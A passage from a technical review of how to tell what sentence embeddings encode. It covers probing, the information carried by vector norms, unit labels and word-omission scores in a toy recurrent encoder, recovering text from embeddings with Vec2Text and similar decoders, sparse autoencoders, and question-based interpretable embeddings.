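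The same can happen when someone removes a property on purpose. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, used a published method to erase gender bias from BERT's word vectors. They looked at words such as "captain" and "lipstick", which refer to neither sex but whose vectors lie closer to male or female words. A linear probe could tell the two groups apart with 99.95% accuracy before the erasure and 48.7% afterwards, slightly worse than guessing. But the correlation between a word's bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours only fell from 0.638 to 0.601.

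The erasure method removes linear information, so a linear probe was almost guaranteed to fail. Levy and colleagues recommend adding tests without a trained classifier, like the one with neighbours. Such tests have weaknesses too. "Lipstick" and "skirts" would probably be close because of their topic alone, so part of the remaining correlation may have little to do with gender.

### Information in the norm

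A probe can read anything in a vector, including its norm, which is easy to overlook when one thinks of a vector as a list of coordinates. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested what the norm contributes. They averaged word vectors, either from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, or from BERT, and ran Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks on the results. In one version they randomized each vector's norm and kept its direction, and in another they randomized the direction and kept the norm. If a probe still does better than chance with random directions, the norm must carry some of the information. The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

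| Average of | Task | Unchanged | Random norm | Random direction | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors | Length | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| GloVe vectors | Tree depth | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.514 | 0.501 |
| BERT vectors | Tense | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.501 | 0.498 |
| BERT vectors | Swapped words | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 | 0.497 |
| BERT vectors | Odd word | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 | 0.500 |

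The vector's norm, or length, carries a little information about some properties and none about others, and which properties it reflects depends on the system. In BERT, sentences with swapped words or an odd word tend to have shorter vectors. Klubička and Kelleher suspect that this comes from BERT's attention mechanism, which uses the norms of word vectors to control how much each word contributes.

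The first row complicates Adi and colleagues' explanation of how averages encode length. If the probe depended on the shrinking norm, randomising the norm should have done serious damage, but the score only fell from 0.948 to 0.938. A likely reason is that real word vectors do not have a mean of exactly zero. If their mean is $\mu$, the average for a sentence of $n$ words is roughly

$$\mu + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n},$$

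where $\varepsilon$ is random variation whose size doesn't depend on $n$. As the sentence gets longer, the average moves closer to $\mu$, so its direction changes as well as its norm. The probe can then estimate the sentence's length from the direction alone. Adi and colleagues used word2vec vectors instead of GloVe, and the norm may matter more there.

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's norm, so a probe can detect a property that is encoded only in the norm and has no effect on the similarity scores users see.

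### Probes on current sentence embeddings

Researchers still use Conneau and colleagues' tasks. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) applies eight of them to skip-thought vectors and to recent transformer encoders. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses them layer by layer on large language models, and *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) translates four of them into French and Chinese. The old problems with controls also persist. According to *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025), most studies still lack statistical baselines, which makes it hard to judge whether the embeddings offer any advantage.

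Sentence length remains the most troublesome confound. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, tested whether the number of propositions, or minimal units of meaning, in a sentence can be read from its embedding. They trained linear probes on about 5,000 Wikipedia sentences that people had divided into propositions. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human counts, but counting words and punctuation marks gives 0.81, which is better than two of the three probes. After they removed the effect of length, the probes still had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.49. In pairs of equally long sentences, the probes picked the one with more propositions 67% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the embeddings do encode something beyond length, but much less than one would infer from the 0.83 correlation alone.

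The number of propositions in a sentence was about as decodable from a small 2021 encoder as from a much larger one from 2025. A pilot study by the same team had suggested a large difference, with a correlation of 0.14 for the old encoder and 0.58 for the new one. But the pilot used only 48 sentences, far fewer than the number of embedding dimensions, and rescaled the vectors using statistics from the test sentences. Under these conditions the probe can in effect memorise the answers, even for sentences held out of its training. Li and colleagues retracted the pilot's results and describe the mistake as a warning, because the numbers had looked plausible. Their final probes still underestimate the count for the longest tenth of the sentences, by 1.5 to 2.3 propositions on average.

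Probes also find much syntax in current encoders, though often before the encoder has combined its states into one vector. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) probed the vectors of single words in three transformer encoders. In one of them, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 89% accuracy and a non-linear one with 94%, and they conclude that the encoders represent most syntactic information linearly. Their baselines used shuffled inputs and random predictions, so they don't show how accurate a probe could be just by recognising words. Dalvi and colleagues' baseline, which only recognised words, scored slightly above 89% on another corpus, so the linear probe could be doing little more than that. Tehenan and colleagues also traced what remains after the word vectors are averaged, and found that nouns, verbs and proper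 names contributed most to the sentence vector and punctuation far less.

A stricter design checks whether a probe generalises. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses a simple probe, the difference between the average vector of grammatical sentences and that of ungrammatical ones. If this direction represents grammaticality, it should also work for kinds of error absent from the data used to compute it, and it should fail on properties that merely correlate with grammaticality. Few earlier studies included the second requirement, which would have exposed the problem with the probe that seemed to read word order from an average.

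Probes also show that cosine similarity is a poor guide to what two vectors have in common. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared two sentence vectors from the same transformer, one that averages the vectors of all the words and one taken from a special position at the start. In Electra, the two vectors for a sentence are almost at right angles, so their cosine is close to zero, yet linear probes did about equally well on both across tests of morphology, syntax and meaning. In RoBERTa, the two vectors are very similar by cosine, but the probes' results differed widely.

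Nastase and Merlo then trained a small network to recognise a sentence's pattern of noun, verb and prepositional phrases from one kind of Electra vector, and it still worked when tested on the other. The two kinds of vector therefore encode the pattern in much the same way. One possible explanation is that each kind consists mostly of a large constant part, which determines the cosine, while the information about the sentence lies in small variations around it. The raw Mamba states that Wagh and Singh examined may be an extreme case.

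## Can unit labels or word scores reveal what the embedding holds?

A probe takes the finished vector as its input. A unit's label describes the network while it is processing the sentence, and a word score measures how far the vector moves when the sentence changes. We need a further inference to get from either one to what the vector contains. We can test that inference in the toy encoder, because we know what both units do and can compute every score exactly.

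### A label can stop applying before the sentence ends

Karpathy and colleagues found a cell that is on inside quotation marks and off outside them. If the text continues after the closing mark, the cell's final value need not show that there was a quotation. Lakretz and colleagues found number units that store the subject's number until the verb, after which the gates can overwrite it. Both labels are correct, but they don't necessarily describe what the final state holds.

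Whether a unit's label applies to the embedding also depends on how the encoder combines its states. Max pooling keeps a unit's highest value wherever it occurs in the sentence, which suits labels based on peak activation. Mean pooling reduces that value, so a unit that is at 1 on one word of a twenty-word sentence and at 0 on the rest ends up at 0.05. If the embedding is an LSTM's last hidden state, a closed output gate can keep a cell's value out of it. A label therefore also needs to be checked against the vector the encoder outputs.

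Even labels that pass this check usually cover little of the vector. Kádár and colleagues gave examples for five of the 1,024 units in each network, and some properties may have no unit of their own. Nastase and Merlo conclude that transformer sentence vectors encode linguistic information in weighted combinations of coordinates. A single coordinate may track something shallow, such as length, but not a feature such as phrase type. They trained a network to recognise 14 phrase patterns, and it compressed 768 coordinates into five numbers. With BERT and Electra, it did very well even when given the vector of one random token from the sentence. Because recurrent networks have gates, there is more reason to expect them to keep properties in separate units, but sentiment was spread over many units in an LSTM too.

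### A correct label that misses the word order

Every unit in the toy encoder has a label. The first represents animals and the second represents "chase". The table gives the embeddings and omission scores for two orders of the same three words.

| Sentence | Embedding | First word | "chase" | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs chase cats | (0.7, 0.25) | 0.007 | 0.058 | 0.149 |
| cats chase dogs | (0.85, 0.1) | 0.00003 | 0.007 | 0.451 |

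The second unit rises only at "chase", so "detector for chase" is a fair label. Both sentences contain "chase" once, but the last word overwrites more of the unit's value when that word is "dogs". This difference let a probe tell the two word orders apart.

Collecting the unit's top contexts would not reveal this, because its activation peaks at "chase", reaching 0.5 in both sentences. A better label would be "chase, minus whatever later words have overwritten", but that is still somewhat ambiguous, because the two-word text "chase cats" also ends at 0.25.

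The word scores do differ between the two sentences, and in both the last animal scores highest. But they don't show whether the vector records the order. To see why, imagine two other encoders that add up one vector per word. The order-blind encoder uses one vector for each word, wherever it occurs. The positional encoder uses a different vector for each combination of word and position. Let all these vectors have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, and let us score a word by replacing it with a blank, so that the other words keep their positions. In both encoders, every word of a three-word sentence then scores

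$$1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.184.$$

The order-blind encoder gives "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" the same embedding, and the positional encoder gives them different ones. Since all the scores are equal, no analysis of them could reveal which encoder keeps the order.

### Influence and content can come apart

In "cats chase dogs", the score of "cats" is only 0.00003, which makes it tempting to conclude that the embedding has lost the word. But we can recover the whole sentence from (0.85, 0.1) by running the encoder backwards. Solving the update rule for the old state gives

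$$\text{old} = \frac{\text{new} - z \times \text{candidate}}{1 - z}.$$

No state of this encoder has a negative coordinate, so the last word can't have been "chase", which would require a second coordinate of −0.8 in the state before it. If the last word had been "cats", the previous state would have been (0.7, 0.2), and the only possible state before that is (0.4, 0.4), which no word can produce. So the last word was "dogs", and the state before it was (0.25, 0.5). Only "chase" leads to that state, from (0.5, 0), and only "cats" leads to (0.5, 0), from the starting state. The full sentence, "cats chase dogs", can therefore be recovered, including the word with almost no influence.

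Conversely, a word can have a high omission score but leave no trace in the embedding. Suppose the vocabulary also includes "sorry", with a z of 1 and a candidate of (0, 0), so that it resets the state to zero. "Dogs, sorry, cats chase" has the embedding (0.25, 0.5). Without "sorry" it would be (0.45, 0.5), so the word's omission score is 0.036, more than a thousand times that of "cats" in the other sentence. Yet "cats chase" also has the embedding (0.25, 0.5), so the vector contains no trace of "sorry", which affected it only by erasing the contribution of "dogs".

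Both examples are extreme, but the reason behind them applies to word scores in general. A word score measures how far the vector moves, while the information a vector holds depends on which sentences get different vectors, however small the difference. A high score also doesn't show which information the encoder kept. "Dogs" could score highly because the vector records that the text is about animals, that it mentions dogs in particular, or that dogs did the chasing.

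If a change to the sentence leaves the vector exactly the same, the vector cannot record what changed. This suggests testing for a property by changing that property, instead of always deleting a word. For example, swapping the two animals in the toy sentence tests for word order. The swap changes the vector's direction by 0.025, on the same scale as the omission score, whereas it changes nothing for an encoder that only adds up word vectors. The test detects order, but it doesn't show how another program could use that information.

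### How much of the text can a decoder recover?

Running a real encoder backwards isn't practical, because each step has thousands of possible words and errors grow. In the toy encoder, stepping back past "cats" or "chase" doubles any error in the vector, and stepping back past "dogs" multiplies it by five. Researchers therefore train a second network to reconstruct the text.

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tried to recover the set of words in a sentence, without their order, from its embedding. One of their encoders was an LSTM with 1,200-number embeddings, trained on 40 million sentences from books to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors. This task did not require the encoder to preserve exact words. The decoder received only the embedding and predicted one word at a time. About 62% of the words it predicted were in the sentence, and it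 found 64% of the sentence's words. When they trained the decoder on Wikipedia instead of books, both figures fell by only about two percentage points. Some of the correct predictions must be common words that any guesser would include.

A more cautious decoder judged each word in the vocabulary separately. Of the words it named, 91% were in the sentence, but it found only 39% of the sentence's words. How much information the same vector appears to hold can therefore depend on the decoder.

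They also tried to make the LSTM's embeddings less revealing by training the encoder against a simulated attacker. Making the words harder to recover lowered the encoder's performance on practical tasks, while making the author harder to identify had little effect on performance. They conclude that word information is harder to remove than authorship. This fits Conneau and colleagues' finding that embeddings tend to do better on practical tasks when a probe can recover the words from them.

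Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered complete texts from their embeddings, with the words in order. Their method, Vec2Text, begins with a guess based on the embedding. It encodes the guess, then gives a correcting network the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The network produces a new guess, and the cycle repeats. The encoder was GTR-base, a transformer with 768-number embeddings, and the texts were 32 tokens long. None of the first guesses matched the text exactly. After 50 rounds, 41% of the texts were recovered exactly, and a search that followed several candidate corrections in parallel raised this to 92%.

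One example concerns the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the wrong date and place of birth, and its embedding had a cosine of 0.85 with the target. The second still had the wrong day and town, although its cosine was already 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was perfect, so a cosine difference of about 0.01 separated the wrong birthday from the right one.

| Study | Encoder | Text | Recovered |
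|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Raghunathan | LSTM | sentences from books | 64% of the words, without order |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92% of texts exactly |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI's ada-002 | about 32 tokens | 61% of texts exactly |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI's ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8% of texts exactly |

Recovery falls steeply as texts get longer, though many of the words are still recovered. For the 81-token texts, the overlap between the recovered and true tokens scored 84 out of 100. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results using the decoders Morris and colleagues released, and also found that the method is sensitive to length.

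The newest recovery rates are lower. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to GTR-base and to commercial encoders from OpenAI and Mistral, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Exact recovery ranged from 6% for snippets of code with GTR-base to 47% for health-related instructions with OpenAI's encoder. These rates don't show that newer encoders hold less, because both studies tested GTR-base and its rate fell from 92% to at most 15%. Elaasar and Lopes used different texts, trained their decoders for fewer passes over the data and allowed only five rounds of correction without a parallel search. A low recovery rate, like a failed probe, may therefore reflect a weak decoder.

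A high rate has a different problem, because the decoder's knowledge of language may account for part of it. Many of the health-related instructions follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which the decoder could complete with little help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes point out that they did not test a decoder without the embedding, so they can't separate what the embedding contributed from what the decoder did. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes this comparison, which measures the probability the decoder assigns to the original words with and without the embedding. If the embedding raises a word's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, only the increase is evidence about the embedding.

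Guessing from knowledge of English can't explain every recovery, however. Seputis and colleagues recovered some passwords from their embeddings, including some hard ones, for which such knowledge is little help. Recovery also depends heavily on encoding each guess. In a comparison by Morris and colleagues, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52% of texts exactly when the network received the embedding of its latest guess, and 4% when it didn't.

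All of these models except Song and Raghunathan's LSTM are transformers, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a GRU. But the results make it unlikely that an embedding holds only what a few unit labels or high-scoring words suggest.

### What can the older methods add?

Exact wording may account for only a tiny part of the variation between embeddings. A decoder can use these small differences even though they hardly affect search. Morris and colleagues added random noise to GTR-base's vectors and measured both reconstruction and search. At one noise level, search quality fell by only 2%, while the overlap between the reconstructed and original text fell to 13% of its previous value.

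Word scores can help predict how a system that uses the embeddings will behave. In the toy encoder, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase dogs" have the embeddings (0.85, 0.1) and (0.88, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.99999. A decoder with the exact numbers can identify the first animal, but the difference has almost no effect on a search engine that ranks by cosine. The tiny omission score of "cats" is therefore a good guide to the search engine's behavior, though a poor one to what a decoder can recover. A probe trained to detect which words occur would not predict that behavior. Word scores also show what the encoder responds to in a particular sentence, and nobody has to choose a property to look for first.

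Unit labels can also describe part of the embedding's content if researchers read the unit at the final step and test the effect of changing it. Radford and colleagues did both with the sentiment unit. They used its final value to sort reviews, and holding it at a fixed value changed the sentiment of the text the network wrote. The unit's value in the embedding therefore reveals something about the review, or at least about its most recent words.

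Their intervention tested the unit's effect on text the network generates, though, and a program that receives the embedding may use the coordinate differently. If that program is a linear classifier, we can calculate the effect directly, because the unit adds its value times its weight to the score. For a more complex program, we would have to change the coordinate in the finished embedding and compare the outputs. Neither test explains the rest of the embedding.

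### Sparse features

A newer approach is to label directions in the finished embedding instead of units in the network. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each embedding from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. In the version that *Xetrieval* (2026) uses to explain search results, an embedding $x$ becomes a list of non-negative feature strengths $c$, from which the network computes an approximation:

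$$c = g(x), \qquad \hat x = Wc + b.$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. At most $k$ features may be active for any text, and training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$. A language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of that feature.

The dictionary normally has more features than the embedding has coordinates. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) justifies this by citing superposition, in which features overlap and are hard to read from single coordinates. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) traces the idea of sparse, readable sentence embeddings back to at least 2018. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Wu and colleagues were among the first to train sparse autoencoders on text embeddings from large language models,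 using more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. They also found families of features that represent related concepts at different levels of abstraction.

The features can be very specific. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a dictionary of 12,288 features, including ones for critics' reviews of songs and albums, places hit hard by storms, and the punk band the Ramones.

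This solves two of the problems with unit labels. The features describe the vector that the encoder outputs, so their labels apply to the last step rather than an earlier one, and a feature can combine many coordinates. The method needs only stored vectors and the texts they came from, so it works for embeddings from a GRU or an LSTM.

Feature labels are no more reliable than hidden-unit labels because both come from the strongest activations, so a feature for racing can still look like one for horse racing. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) checks features of sentence representations against concepts known in advance by measuring how often a feature is more active on examples with the concept than on examples without it. Ordinary sparse autoencoders reconstructed the representations well, but their features matched the concepts less closely than those of autoencoders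 trained with the right answers.

A good approximation can also leave out something important. Training penalises large errors most, while the noise experiment suggests that exact wording depends on small differences. A sparse autoencoder could therefore account for nearly all the variation in a set of embeddings and still lose the date in a sentence. The list of active features would not show this loss, but running Vec2Text on $\hat x$ instead of $x$ would test for it directly.

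As with units, testing the effect of changing a feature gives stronger evidence than naming it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* mentions LangSAE, which removes features associated with particular languages from embeddings to improve search across languages. If search improves, the removed features affected the similarity scores, even if their labels are wrong.

### Embeddings made of answers

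Another option is to build an embedding whose coordinates have stated meanings. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), each coordinate is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is about health. With the questions "Does the text mention an animal?", "Does it mention chasing?" and "Does a dog do the chasing?", "dogs chase cats" would become (1, 1, 1) and "cats chase dogs" (1, 1, 0). The third coordinate makes the difference in word order easy to read, but only because someone included a question that depends on it.

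Oda and colleagues had a language model write the questions. They sorted about 6.8 million texts into four levels of clusters, splitting each cluster into smaller ones at the next level. For every cluster, the model proposed ten questions whose answer should be "yes" for texts inside it and "no" for texts outside. After they removed near-duplicates, 13,914 questions remained at the deepest level.

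The table shows how much this readability reduces accuracy. The scores are out of 100 and cover judging how similar two sentences are, grouping texts by topic, and search. The first row gives the best conventional encoder in the comparison for each task.

| Embedding | Similarity | Grouping | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional encoder | 85.9 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
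| 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 861 questions | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |

In these results, the network answers "yes" only when it is more than 50% sure. A threshold of about 30% works somewhat better but produces many more positive answers for a person to read. The loss is moderate for similarity and grouping and severe for search. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, scores 43.2 on the same search tasks, well above any of the question-based embeddings, and is also easy to interpret. Search often depends on a particular name or term, which a fixed list of questions is unlikely to cover. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* similarly attributes the weaker results of earlier question-based embeddings to the difficulty of finding a set of questions that works for all kinds of text.

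Thousands of answers are also too many to read. Oda and colleagues shorten an explanation by replacing detailed questions with more general ones from the level above. For many pairs of levels, a separate model classified more than 67% of the detailed questions as implying their replacements, so in a sizeable minority of cases the summary may not follow from the details.

The meaning of each question is clear, but small networks produce the answers from a conventional embedding. The system therefore still contains an opaque vector, and a "yes" is only a prediction. In one of Oda and colleagues' examples, the text is a search query about what blood pressure is too low, and the system outputs "yes" for whether the article is likely to be used in academic settings or coursework.
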